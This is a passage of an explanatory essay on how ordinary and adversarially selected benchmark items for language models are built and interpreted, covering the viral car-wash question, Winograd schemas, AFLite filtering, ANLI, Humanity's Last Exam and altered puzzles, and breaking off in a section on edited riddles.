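# What typical and adversarial test items show about what language models can do

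## What typical and adversarial test items are

A language model is a program that has learned to answer in words by training on a very large amount of text. Researchers evaluate these models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions and tasks with a method of scoring the answers. Most benchmarks contain ordinary questions, but some contain questions that people wrote or selected because models get them wrong. A model that does well on ordinary questions may do badly on these. Researchers disagree about whether such a gap means that the model lacks an ability, that it has the ability but doesn't use it, or that the test is flawed. A question that spread across social media in February 2026 set off the same disagreement on a small scale.

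### The car-wash question

A person wants to wash a car, and the car wash is 50 metres away. Should the person walk or drive? The answer is to drive, since the car has to be at the car wash. The question began as a post on the social network Mastodon by someone who had tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral. All four answered "walk", according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026).

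Opper, a company that sells access to many models through one gateway, then put the question to 53 of them (Wunderlich, 2026, *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*). Each model received the question with no other instructions and had to choose between "drive" and "walk" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 of the 53 answered "drive". When Opper asked every model ten more times, only five answered "drive" every time: Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models (3 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.0 Flash Lite). Thirty-three never answered "drive" in those ten runs. Nearly all the wrong answers relied on the same reasoning, that 50 metres is a short way and walking saves fuel.

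As a control, Rapidata, a company that collects human answers to such questions, offered the same two options to 10,000 people. Of these, 71.5% said drive, with a margin of error under one percentage point. Seven of the models did better than that over their ten runs, and GPT-5 was about level, with seven right out of ten. (Wunderlich writes that people beat 48 of the 53 models, but the scores in the same article put the number at 46.) The survey doesn't show why the other 28.5% said walk. They may have answered in haste or pictured some other errand.

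These results are thin evidence about models in general, because they come from one question and only ten runs per model. A model that says "drive" 90% of the time will still get all ten runs right about a third of the time. The article also ends by recommending that developers supply models with examples and background information, a service Opper sells. This is a reason to treat the article's explanation of the counts with care, but not to doubt the counts themselves. The list of models that pass also changes between tests. In Opper's *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models, 22 said "walk" and 12 said "drive". GPT-5.5 said "drive", while Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4 said "walk", although Grok 4 had said "drive" in all ten runs of the earlier test.

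### The terms

An *item* is one question or task in a benchmark, with a rule for scoring the answer. A *typical item*, which some researchers call prototypical, presents a problem in its usual form. For the choice between walking and driving, it might ask how to get to a bakery 50 metres away to buy a loaf of bread. A *shortcut* is a rule that gives the right answer on typical items without the ability being tested. A likely shortcut here is "if it is near, walk". An *adversarial item* is one built or selected so that models, or a particular shortcut, give the wrong answer. For example, the walking shortcut fails if the question is how to get to a nearby car wash to wash the car, because the car has to be there.

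A model may also answer correctly without having the ability being tested. In Opper's single run, two Perplexity models, Sonar and Sonar Pro, answered "drive", arguing that walking burns calories and that producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. The scoring rule counts that as correct. In the ten later runs, Sonar gave the same argument but concluded "walk" every time. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) raise the concern that a model that simply favours driving would pass too, so they pair such questions with versions in which the car can stay at home.

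An *unrealistic item* describes a situation that would rarely or never arise in use. Whether an item is unrealistic is separate from whether it is adversarial. Washing a car is an ordinary errand, even if few people would need to ask how to get to the car wash. By contrast, *Adversarial testing*, a set of lecture slides (Potts, 2020), reproduces a question by the computer scientist Hector Levesque about whether a crocodile could run a steeplechase. Nobody needs to know the answer, but a reader can work it out from the length of a crocodile's legs and the height of the hedges, and a program probably couldn't find it already written down.

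*Competence* is what a system is able to do, and *performance* is what it does under given test conditions. Scores measure performance, and any claim about competence is an inference from them. Wunderlich writes of the 33 models that never said drive that the correct answer "isn't accessible to them", but later writes that models "don't fail because they lack the capability". Opper's runs don't show which claim is right, but changing the test conditions can help. Jo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a version with the car wash 100 metres away, and it said drive in none of 20 trials. It said drive in 17 of 20 when the prompt made it write down the situation and the task before answering. The prompt added no facts about the car, so for that model at least, missing knowledge is a poor explanation of its score of zero. Most of us would also hesitate to blame missing knowledge for the wrong answers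 in Rapidata's survey of people, and psychologists have long separated a person's mistakes from what the person is able to do.

*Elicitation* refers to the prompt, examples, tools and reasoning time that a tester uses to bring out an ability. Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, attributes the car-wash failures to elicitation. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, he says that the failing models are typically small or have "thinking" switched off, meaning that they do not write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. Opper's results only partly support this. Grok-4-1 scored eight out of ten with reasoning and zero without. But the reasoning models Kimi K2 Thinking and Sonar Reasoning Pro scored two and zero, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time.

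The remaining possibility is that the test is bad. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes it for machine learning as how well a benchmark's data and scoring represent the task, and cites other researchers' view that no simple check can establish it. The car-wash question may test whether a model notices an unstated requirement, or whether it can guess what the person asking an odd question wants. Marina Danilevsky, also of IBM, thinks it is about the user's intent, and says that a deliberately murky question will naturally get a poor answer. That complaint seems weak for this wording, because the question opens by stating the purpose of the trip, and walking makes sense only if one adds something, such as a plan to buy sponges.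 The complaint is stronger against larger claims, such as the claim that a model that fails this question cannot reason about everyday life.

### Two meanings of "adversarial"

Potts distinguishes standard from adversarial evaluation by procedure. In a standard evaluation, researchers create a dataset by a single process, set part of it aside, develop the system on the rest and report its accuracy on the part set aside. In an adversarial evaluation, they develop the system on whatever data are available, then test it on new examples that they "suspect or know" to be challenging. Choosing examples that researchers suspect are challenging is quite different in practice from choosing examples that they know are challenging.

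The only way to know that an item is hard for a model is to test the model on it. A *selected* adversarial item is in the test set because some model, called the *adversary model*, got it wrong. If the set contains only that model's failures, its score on the set starts at zero. This score doesn't measure how often the model fails on questions in general. Selection also doesn't explain the failures, since an item with a mistake in its answer key passes the filter along with the hard ones. The items may not be especially hard for a different model.

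Suspecting that an item is hard requires an idea of how the model gets its answers. Someone constructing an adversarial item starts from a shortcut the model might use and arranges the facts so that the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Potts takes an example from a 2017 study by Jia and Liang, who tested systems that answer questions about a passage. One passage says that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38, and the question asks for the quarterback who was 38 in that game. Jia and Liang added a sentence about a quarterback named Jeff Dean, who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The sentence is irrelevant to the question but shares much of its vocabulary, and a system that had answered correctly changed its answer to Jeff Dean. Across the test, the best of 16 systems fell from a score of 81.1 to 39.4, and the system that had ranked seventh came first. A failure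 like this is evidence that a system matches words instead of reading, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the test's designer has ruled out other causes.

The car-wash question is adversarial in both senses. Its wording mentions a short distance, which suggests walking, although the purpose of the trip requires driving, and it became famous because chatbots failed it. We do not know how many other everyday questions people tried that month but did not post because the chatbots got them right.

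### Four possible results

When a study reports typical and adversarial items separately, a model can pass or fail each kind, which gives four possible results. Each result has more than one explanation.

| Typical items | Adversarial items | First reading | A rival reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The model has the ability. | The adversarial items were in the training data, and the model reproduces the stored answers (*memorisation*). |
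| Pass | Fail | The model relies on a shortcut and lacks the ability. | The model has the ability, and the test conditions do not bring it out. |
| Fail | Pass | The model favours the unusual answer whether or not the facts call for it. | The scoring rule marks good answers to typical items as wrong. |
| Fail | Fail | The model lacks the ability. | The prompt, the answer format or the scoring hides the ability. |

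The rival readings are plausible. Jo's first scoring program looked for the words "walk" and "drive" and classed every response that discussed both as ambiguous, so it returned 0% for every prompt, including those that later turned out to work. As for memorisation, Sonar Pro's justification for its answer in Opper's later poll was that the question is a known benchmark called the car wash test. Danilevsky says the question is no longer useful because models have learned it from Reddit. But 22 models answered "walk" in the later poll, which suggests that this is true of some models at best.

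Most of the dispute concerns the second row, where a model passes typical items but fails adversarial ones. Potts adds that the fault may lie in the training data. If those data never included a case where someone needed a car to go somewhere nearby, the model had no chance to learn that the shortcut has exceptions. The remedy might then be better data rather than a different kind of model.

### Early adversarial evaluation

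Smith (2012), in *Adversarial Evaluation for Models of Natural Language*, proposed making the adversary a formal part of testing. The standard practice was to compare a system's output with experts' annotations, and Smith feared that reusing the same annotated texts for years would lead researchers to fit their systems to the quirks of those texts. Smith's scheme has three performers. John chooses real texts that show a phenomenon of interest, and Zellig produces a corrupted version of each. Claude (named after Claude Shannon and unconnected with the present-day models) sees both versions in random order and has to pick out the corrupted one. The score is the share of pairs that Claude gets right, which Claude tries to raise and Zellig tries to lower.

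If Zellig merely copies the original, no Claude can beat 50%, and if Zellig produces gibberish, every Claude will do well. Smith wrote that a good Zellig "stumps the Claudes of the day", though not all to the same degree. Difficulty is therefore relative to current systems. Smith also acknowledged the risk that researchers would focus on the score and lose sight of language.

*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed building the difficulty into the test items by using pairs of nearly identical sentences. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy. If "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. A rule that ignores the swapped word, such as "choose the noun nearest the pronoun", gets one sentence of each pair wrong, so it scores 50%. The proposal also excluded pairs that could be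 solved by word association. For example, in a sentence about women who stopped taking pills because "they" were pregnant, the association between "women" and "pregnant" is enough to give the answer. Suitable pairs were slow to write, and Davis managed about three an hour.

Systems did poorly on the schemas for some years. At a contest in 2016 the best one scored 58%, too low for a prize, according to NYU's web page *The Winograd Schema Challenge*. By November 2019 a system had reached 90.1% on the standard set of 273 sentences. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, who include two of the three original proposers, concluded in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) that solving the schemas does not show an ability to reason with common sense. Any rule that ignores the swapped word fails, but some statistical regularities that involve the word can still give the right answer, and the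 language models of 2019 had learned from far more text than the proposers had in mind. The schemas were supposed to resist simple counts of which words occur together, but Kocijan and colleagues concede that this was hard to check. The proposers had suggested testing it with Google, which can give different users different results and searches text that keeps changing.

Language researchers were already publishing test suites in the 1990s. The designers of a test suite list the kinds of item that a system should handle and write examples of each, however rare. Raji and colleagues contrast this with the usual benchmark, whose items are sampled from a larger collection, so that common kinds of item are common in the test. The choice can change a score a great deal. Suppose that distance alone gives the right answer to 95 of every 100 walk-or-drive questions. A model that used only this shortcut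 would score 95% on a sampled benchmark, but 50% on a suite in which half the items resemble the car wash question. The 95% is a fair estimate of how often the model would be right in use, provided that the sample resembles that use. The 50% depends on how many items of each kind the designers chose to write, so the useful result from the suite is the separate score for each kind.

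## Items kept because models got them wrong

Researchers use a model's failures to select test items in two ways. They can take a large existing set of items and remove those that are easy for a model, or ask people to write items while a model answers each one, and keep the items it gets wrong. Both methods produce test sets on which good models score badly, but it is harder to work out what those scores mean.

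### Filtering a finished set

The best-known filter is AFLite, short for "lightweight adversarial filtering". Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, introduced it after models had reached about 90% on the Winograd schemas. They suspected that the models were exploiting regularities that nobody had noticed. Paid online workers wrote 77,000 new sentences in the style of the schemas, in pairs. Other workers then checked each sentence, and about 53,000 passed. The filtering went as follows:

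1. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, on a sample of the items, then discarded the 6,000 items they had used for this.
2. They used RoBERTa to turn each of the remaining 47,000 items into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the item.
3. They picked 10,000 items at random and trained a linear classifier on them. This is a very simple program that predicts the answer from a weighted sum of the numbers. It then predicted the answers to all the other items. They repeated this step 64 times with different random picks.
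4. They gave each item a score, the number of correct predictions divided by the number of all predictions for that item. Only classifiers that had not trained on the item counted, which in the first pass means about 50 of the 64.
5. They removed the 500 items with the highest scores, as long as those scores were at least 0.75. They then went back to step 3 with the items that were left, and stopped when fewer than 500 items qualified for removal.

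Filtering with AFLite left 12,282 items. If even a simple linear classifier can predict an item's answer, some regularity in the item probably gives it away, and the researchers don't need to know in advance what that regularity is. AFLite removed a pair about a monkey that loved some balls and ignored some blocks because it found them "exciting" or, in the twin sentence, "dull". The pleasant word goes with the thing the monkey loved, so a model can answer by matching the tone of the words. In a pair that AFLite kept, one boy wakes at six and another at nine, and the model must work out which of them had less time to get ready for school. The best model scored 79.1% on the filtered set, and people scored 94%.

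The filter judges sentences one at a time, so it can remove one twin and leave the other. Sakaguchi and colleagues report that about a third of the remaining sentences have no twin, while Kocijan and colleagues report slightly more than half. The new set therefore lost some of the protection against shortcuts that the original's pairs provided. Kocijan and colleagues add that many of the remaining sentences aren't Winograd schemas.

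In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) planted a shortcut in artificial data to test whether AFLite would remove it. The data were points arranged in rings, which a linear classifier cannot separate, but three quarters of the points also carried an extra feature that revealed the correct label. On one dataset, filtering cut the linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, which is about chance. The accuracy of a classifier that could learn the ring shape fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. This is good evidence that the filter works when the shortcut is simple and the real task is learnable.

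The results on real data were less clear. SNLI is a large set of sentence pairs for natural language inference, the task of judging whether the second sentence is true, false or neither, given the first. RoBERTa scored 92.6% on SNLI before filtering and 62.6% after. Filtering also shrank the training set, but that explains little of the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on a random set of the same size. Human accuracy also fell, from 88.1% to 77.8%. Le Bras and colleagues concede that the filter may remove items that are simply easy. Some of the items it keeps also have doubtful answers. One pairs "An older gentleman speaking at a podium" with "A man giving a speech". The answer key lists "neither", but I suspect many readers would have answered "true".

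### Writing until the model fails

In the second method, people write the items. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) built, in three rounds, a test set for the same inference task. The test set is usually called ANLI. A paid writer received a short passage and a target answer, such as "definitely incorrect", and wrote a statement to fit. If the model answered correctly, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first round and ten in the later ones. If it answered incorrectly, the writer explained why it might have failed, and two other people checked the target answer, with a third to break ties. The test sets contain only items that the model got wrong and the checkers confirmed.

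In one item, the passage defines melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The writer, who needed a false statement, wrote that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat. The model answered "true". Two of the three checkers agreed with the writer, and the third chose "neither".

The first round used BERT, released in 2018. It scored 91.3% on SNLI and 0% on the first-round test set, a score that was guaranteed because the set kept only items BERT had got wrong. Later rounds used several versions of RoBERTa, which had also trained on the items from earlier rounds. Each attempt by a writer was tested against one version chosen at random, so the score could be above zero, but the second-round model still got only 19.3% on its own round, where guessing would give 33%.

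The records of the writing process are more informative than these scores. In the first round, 18.3% of the statements fooled the model and passed the check. In the second round, this fell to 8.1%, and the average number of tries per passage rose from 3.4 to 6.4. These figures measure how hard it is for a motivated person to find a failure, and they can be compared between rounds if the writers and passages are similar. The third round added new kinds of text, and the rate rose slightly to 8.6%, but it was 6.9% on Wikipedia passages alone.

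*Dynabench* (2021) turned the procedure into a public web platform, where people try to write items that current models get wrong, over many rounds. The motive was that models were overtaking human scores on new benchmarks within a few years. Facebook AI's *Introducing a new, large-scale dynamic dataset* (2020), the announcement of ANLI, calls the task "impossible to saturate" because researchers can always add a round, but this depends on writers still being able to find errors. Models can still saturate any one test set, and scores from different rounds are not directly comparable, because each round has different items chosen against a different model.

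### What filtering does to rankings

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, asked how much the choice of adversary model matters. They filtered four existing test sets with AFLite, using each of 18 models in turn as the adversary, then tested all 18 on every filtered set. They changed AFLite so that it didn't train its classifiers on test items. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters and did not include GPT-3, so the results are for an earlier generation of models.

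Filtering with stronger adversaries made the tests harder for nearly every model. On MNLI, another inference set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest adversary, a version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%. The effect was smaller on the two sets of multiple-choice common-sense questions, where most models stayed well above chance.

The ranking of the models also changed from one adversary to the next. Part of this may be noise, because when every model scores between 35% and 45%, a few items can move a model several places. But noise doesn't explain why a tested model usually dropped several places, and never rose, when it came from the same pretrained model as the adversary, even though the researchers had trained the two copies separately.

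A third finding, from MNLI and SNLI, is that the five people who had labelled each item agreed less about those that survived a stronger adversary. Phang and colleagues could not tell whether such items are hard, ambiguous or mislabelled. In any of these cases, comparisons between models depend on the items whose answers are most open to dispute. Marking each answer right or wrong is a poor way to score these items. One alternative is to test whether a model can predict how people's answers divide.

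A small example shows why the adversary and closely related models do so badly. Suppose two models each miss 100 of 1,000 items, and 40 of the misses are the same. Both score 90%. If a tester keeps only the first model's misses, the first model scores 0% on them and the second scores 60%. Keeping only the second model's misses reverses the scores. If the models were closely related and shared 90 misses, the second would score 10% on the first one's misses.

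Using both models as adversaries only partly solves the problem. Together they miss 160 different items, and each gets 60 of those right, or 37.5%, so they tie again. A third model might also miss 100 of the original 1,000 items and share 40 misses with each of the first two, including 20 that all three miss. It would then miss only 60 of the 160 and score 62.5%, although it is no better than the other two. Phang and colleagues suggest that a varied group of adversaries might reduce the unfairness, but note that it would cost more and would not fix the disputed answers.

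### Whether the scores say anything about ability

Bowman (2021), who also co-wrote the study by Phang and colleagues, argues in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that absolute scores on test sets collected this way are "meaningless as measures of model capabilities". Bowman points out that if a model makes any errors, however rare, a tester can build a set on which it scores zero. Similar models will also do badly on that set. A score of zero therefore shows that the model isn't perfect, which was already known.

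The same is true of people. Many disagreements between annotators are matters of judgement, so even a careful, well-qualified person will sometimes differ from the majority. A tester could collect those cases into a set on which that person scores 0%, but the score wouldn't show that the person can't read. Bowman grants that AFLite, which relies on weak classifiers, avoids the most direct version of this problem, but says it can still distort scores by any amount.

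The mistake does occur in practice. Bowman cites a 2020 paper by Talmor and colleagues that used ANLI results to claim that language models ignore negation in sentences, with no mention of how the items had been chosen. (Bowman's other complaints include the citing of failures by outdated models as if they were current.)

The argument seems right about low scores but is weaker against high ones. If a model unrelated to the adversary gets 95% of a well-checked set right, it can evidently handle those items, unless it has memorised them.

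In the slides *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks*, Bowman calls adversarial collection "unfixably broken" as a way to make benchmarks. Bowman proposes a slow and simple alternative, which is to decide which uses of language matter, hire careful people to collect a representative sample, and check it thoroughly. The sample can be small because models no longer need a large training set for each benchmark.

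Even so, the slides recommend collecting failures for other purposes, such as producing training data and analysing model behaviour. Results from ANLI support this. An expert in linguistics sorted 500 items from each round by the kind of inference they needed. About 58% relied on outside facts or further reasoning. Items about numbers and dates fell from 38% of the first round to 10% or 17% of the third (the paper gives both figures), while items that depended on word meanings became more common. This suggests that models trained on the earlier failures had improved with numbers and that writers had moved on to other weaknesses. In a separate test, adding ANLI to RoBERTa's training data also raised its score on a set of numerical inferences from 62.1% to 80.6%.

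The gains on ANLI itself are harder to interpret. After training on all the data, RoBERTa scored 48.9% on the second round, while a version that saw only the statements, without the passages, scored 46.3%. Nie and colleagues take the small gap as a sign of how difficult the items are. It also means that most of the improvement over guessing could have come from patterns in how people write the statements, so items kept because models got them wrong can still contain shortcuts.

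The method also leaves room to measure progress. Models that did well on the original Winograd schemas still missed about a fifth of the items in WinoGrande. But Kocijan and colleagues report that a system called UNICORN reached 91.2% in 2021, though they didn't think the rise reflected much progress in common-sense reasoning. General-purpose models have similar WinoGrande scores, with GPT-4 at 87.5% according to *WinoWhat* (2025).

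### Test suites that publish both kinds of item

In the example with two models, a reader who saw only the 60% would badly underestimate the second model. The reader could correct this by also looking at that model's score on the 900 items the tester threw away, which is 93.3%. Some test suites publish scores for both an ordinary part and a filtered part.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a set of more than 130,000 short scenarios about right and wrong. In one type of item, somebody asks for a dog to be walked, and the model judges whether a reply is a reasonable excuse. It is reasonable to reply that the dog went out 30 minutes ago, but not that the neighbours don't walk their dog. ETHICS has a normal test set and a "Hard Test" set made by adversarial filtering, which kept items that models got wrong. The table gives average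 accuracy in percent over the five parts of ETHICS. Guessing scores below 50% because three of the parts count a group of related items as correct only if every answer in it is right.

| Model | Test | Hard Test |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| GPT-3 (a few examples in the prompt) | 39.3 | 32.3 |
| BERT-base | 51.6 | 24.0 |
| BERT-large | 56.1 | 27.7 |
| RoBERTa-large | 68.0 | 44.1 |
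| ALBERT-xxlarge | 71.0 | 47.9 |

BERT-base looks competent on the normal set but does no better than guessing on the hard one. GPT-3 is the weakest of the five models on the normal set but beats both versions of BERT on the hard set. The BERT models may have learned shortcuts from the thousands of ETHICS scenarios they trained on, while GPT-3 saw only a few examples and had little chance to. Or GPT-3 may have been less similar to the model used to filter the items, so the filtering lowered its score less. The scores alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

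TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods, also has two parts. According to *TruthfulQA* (2021), 437 of the questions went through a filter based on GPT-3, and the other 380 did not. The 380 are not typical items, because the writers expected models to get those wrong too, as *On The Truthfulness of 'Surprisingly Likely' Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) points out. The comparison is therefore between questions the writers thought would be hard and questions they knew were hard for one model.

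*Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that two later models from the GPT-3 family did significantly better on the unfiltered part. The study aimed to write new questions equivalent to the old ones, to check whether models had been trained on the originals. It left out the filtered part because the version of GPT-3 that did the filtering is no longer available, and a set selected by one model's failures can't be extended in the same way without that model.

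### Humanity's Last Exam

Researchers still select items because models fail them, as in SaliTrap and *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions to the exam, with $500,000 in prizes for the best. They first had to try each question on several leading models. A question went forward only if the models failed it or, for multiple choice, if they did worse on average than guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that met this standard, and two rounds of expert review reduced them to the final set.

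When the exam came out in January 2025, scores ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the questions without images. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are "partially by design". They say the scores aren't zero because a model's answers vary from one run to the next, so it sometimes gets a question right that it got wrong during the filtering. For the same reason, they warn against reading much into small changes near zero.

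*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) called it plausible that models would pass 50% on its questions by the end of 2025. *ReThinker* (February 2026) reports about 25.4% for Grok-4 on the text-only questions. Grok-4 is a 2025 model, well behind the best models of late 2026, so that figure is only a lower bound on the best current scores.

Unlike the other items in this section, these questions are hard for most people. People find most WinoGrande sentences easy, so a model's failure on them is surprising. One question in the exam asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone supports in hummingbirds. A model that fails it may just not know the answer, so we needn't assume it used a shortcut. Low scores on the exam are evidence about the limits of a model's expert knowledge and reasoning, but not much evidence about whether it understands everyday situations.

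### Choosing items that a model passes half the time

In *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) propose Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, a method that also fits items to a model but doesn't aim to make it fail. They argue that the most useful items are those the model passes about half the time. An item the model always passes or always fails provides little information about exactly how able it is.

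It relies on the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing. Each model *m* has an ability θ and each item *x* has a difficulty β, and the chance that the model passes the item depends only on the difference:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_m − β_x))

If ability equals difficulty, the chance of passing, p, is 50%. If ability is one unit higher, p is 73%, and if it is two units higher, 88%. The information that one trial gives about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), which is greatest at p = 0.5 and about a fifth as large at p = 0.95.

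Wang and colleagues had nine reference models answer each item 40 times. They kept items that at least one of the nine passed between 20% and 80% of the time, and estimated the items' difficulties and the models' abilities together. They did this separately for four kinds of behaviour: refusing harmful requests, not refusing harmless ones, following detailed instructions, and holding to a correct answer when a user objects. A new model then answers items from this bank. If it is much stronger or weaker than the nine, a search program makes new items for it by adding complications to simple requests, and favours those the new model passes about half the time. The nine reference models also answer the new items, which puts those items on the same scale as the bank.

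This avoids the main defect of a test set built from failures, because scores for different models are on one scale and no model starts at zero by construction. The order of item difficulties hardly changed when the researchers left out one reference model at a time. They also tested five models from other families, and in seven of the 20 combinations of model and behaviour, the new model fell outside the range of the nine reference models. On refusing harmful requests, for example, the nine ranged from −0.76 to 1.05, while Falcon-H1R-7B scored 3.60 on the whole bank and 4.91 on a short adaptive test. Adding new items brought these two estimates closer together, to 3.28 and 3.12, but barely narrowed the gap for another model, phi-4.

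The formula also makes the strong assumption that an item is equally difficult for every model. Two models of equal ability should then have the same chance on each item, which rules out the earlier example, where two equally good models reliably missed different things. The researchers' own results don't fully fit this assumption. For one reference model, a small version of DeepSeek-R1, the search found harmful requests that the model refused about half the time. The formula had predicted a refusal rate of 83%, based on the other models' answers. Those items were harder for that model than for others of similar ability, much as the items an adversary fails are harder for that adversary.

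## Well-known puzzles changed so that the usual answer is wrong

A list of a model's failures reveals little about why it failed, so some researchers predict the mistake before they run the test. They change a well-known puzzle so that the usual answer is wrong, then check whether the model gives that answer anyway.

One such problem begins with 100 closed lockers. The first person to walk past opens them all, and the second closes every second locker. The third changes every third locker, opening it if it is closed and closing it if it is open, and so on until 100 people have passed. Ten lockers end up open. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) describes an edit in which only the first two people walk past, which leaves 50 open. Gemini still answered 10. It probably recalled the original problem, since it is hard to see how a model could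 get 10 from the edited question alone.

This inference is weaker when a puzzle has fewer possible wrong answers. If an edit changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no", every error matches the famous answer, whatever caused it. The evidence then has to come from the model's written reasoning, or from an error rate well above what guessing would produce.

### Puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues collected 97 well-known puzzles and made each one trivial with a small edit. They call the results "unpuzzles". In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour?

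The chameleons can't all become the same colour. Divided by 3, the three counts leave remainders of 1, 0 and 2. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2. Adding 2 changes a remainder in the same way as subtracting 1, so all three remainders shift together and stay different. If every chameleon had the same colour, the other two counts would both be 0 and their remainders would be equal, which is impossible.

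The altered puzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. OpenAI's o1 gave the right answer, "yes", but used the remainder argument to reach it. It worked out that maroon was the only final colour the remainders allowed and concluded that all the chameleons could turn maroon. That doesn't follow, because the argument shows only that the remainders don't rule this outcome out. Scoring only the final answer would miss this error.

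Four annotators marked the answers to all 97 pairs by hand. o3 got 87.6% of the original puzzles right and 74.2% of the altered ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 93.8% to 62.9%, and GPT-4o from 75.3% to 19.6%. All ten models did worse on the easy versions. (The text of the paper puts the gaps at between 9.1 and 54 points, but the scores it lists give 13.4 for o3 and 61.9 for Gemini 1.5 Pro.)

The annotators also checked the answers for material from the original puzzle or its solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 36 altered puzzles wrong, and 30 of those answers contained such material, including 20 that nearly repeated the original solution. For o1, 32 of 39 wrong answers contained such material, including 22 that nearly repeated the original solution. There are no counts for o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which often gave only a final answer.

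One of the near copies given to o1 was based on the "Linda problem", a well-known psychology question. The original describes a politically active woman, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The answer is "a bank teller", because two things can't be more likely together than one of them alone. The altered version states that Linda is active in the feminist movement, then asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in that movement. o1 answered "bank teller" and explained why two things together can't be more likely than one, although neither option now combined two things.

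### The same easy puzzles in a new setting

A model might also fail an altered puzzle because it can't solve even the easy version. To test this, Malek and colleagues had o1 and a Gemini Flash model retell 64 of the altered puzzles in new settings, with the same logic and the same answer. In one retelling, the chameleons became football fans (31 of Spurs, 31 of Arsenal and 49 of Chelsea), and whenever two fans of different clubs met, both switched to the third club. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for the 64 puzzles in each form.

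| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52 | 41 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66 | 36 | 48 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Every model did better on the retold puzzles than on the altered ones. Malek and colleagues conclude that the models failed the altered puzzles at least partly because the wording resembles the originals. But o1 still got 41% of the retold puzzles wrong, even though their answers are meant to be obvious. Either recall wasn't its only problem, or some of the retold puzzles were still too similar to the originals. The football version, for example, keeps the unusual rule from the chameleon puzzle.

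Gemini 2.5 Pro got only six of the 97 original puzzles wrong in the hand-marked test, but its score of 72% on the 64 puzzles here means it got 18 wrong, so the two sets of scores can't come from the same marked answers. The difference may be due to the marking, since the 64 puzzles have answers that a program can mark. In this table, o3's score doesn't drop between the original and altered puzzles, and it gets about three more puzzles right with the retelling.

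### Puzzles that had to fool a model

The instructions to the puzzle writers complicate both comparisons. Writers had to choose puzzles that all language models know and readily solve. After each edit, they had to check that large models still gave the original answer or used the original solution, and try a different edit if not. The writers therefore selected originals that models get right and altered versions that models get wrong. Malek and colleagues, by contrast, kept a retold puzzle only if the model that wrote it then answered it correctly.

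Selection like this could produce the whole pattern without any recall. Suppose a model gets one easy puzzle in five wrong because the wording is confusing. Writers who keep only the puzzles it fails will collect the confusing ones, and its score on them will be close to zero. If someone then rewrites each puzzle until the model gets it right, the confusing wording will disappear and the score will rise to nearly 100%.

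The size of the real effect is therefore uncertain. GPT-4o gained 19 points without retelling any puzzles, while o1 gained nine, so the retelling didn't favour only the models that did it. But wording that is clear to one model may be clearer to the others too.

Selection does not explain the content of the wrong answers well. Confusing wording might lead a model to fail the Linda question, but it probably wouldn't lead the model to defend the answer to a different question. The writers were looking for this kind of mistake, so it is probably more common in the set than among trivial edits in general. The set is good evidence that models sometimes make the mistake, even models that reason before they answer. To find out how often, researchers would need edits that nobody had tried on a model first.

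### Riddles without the trick

Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, describe no such check. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The reader has to realise that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version, he rides out on Monday, the next day.

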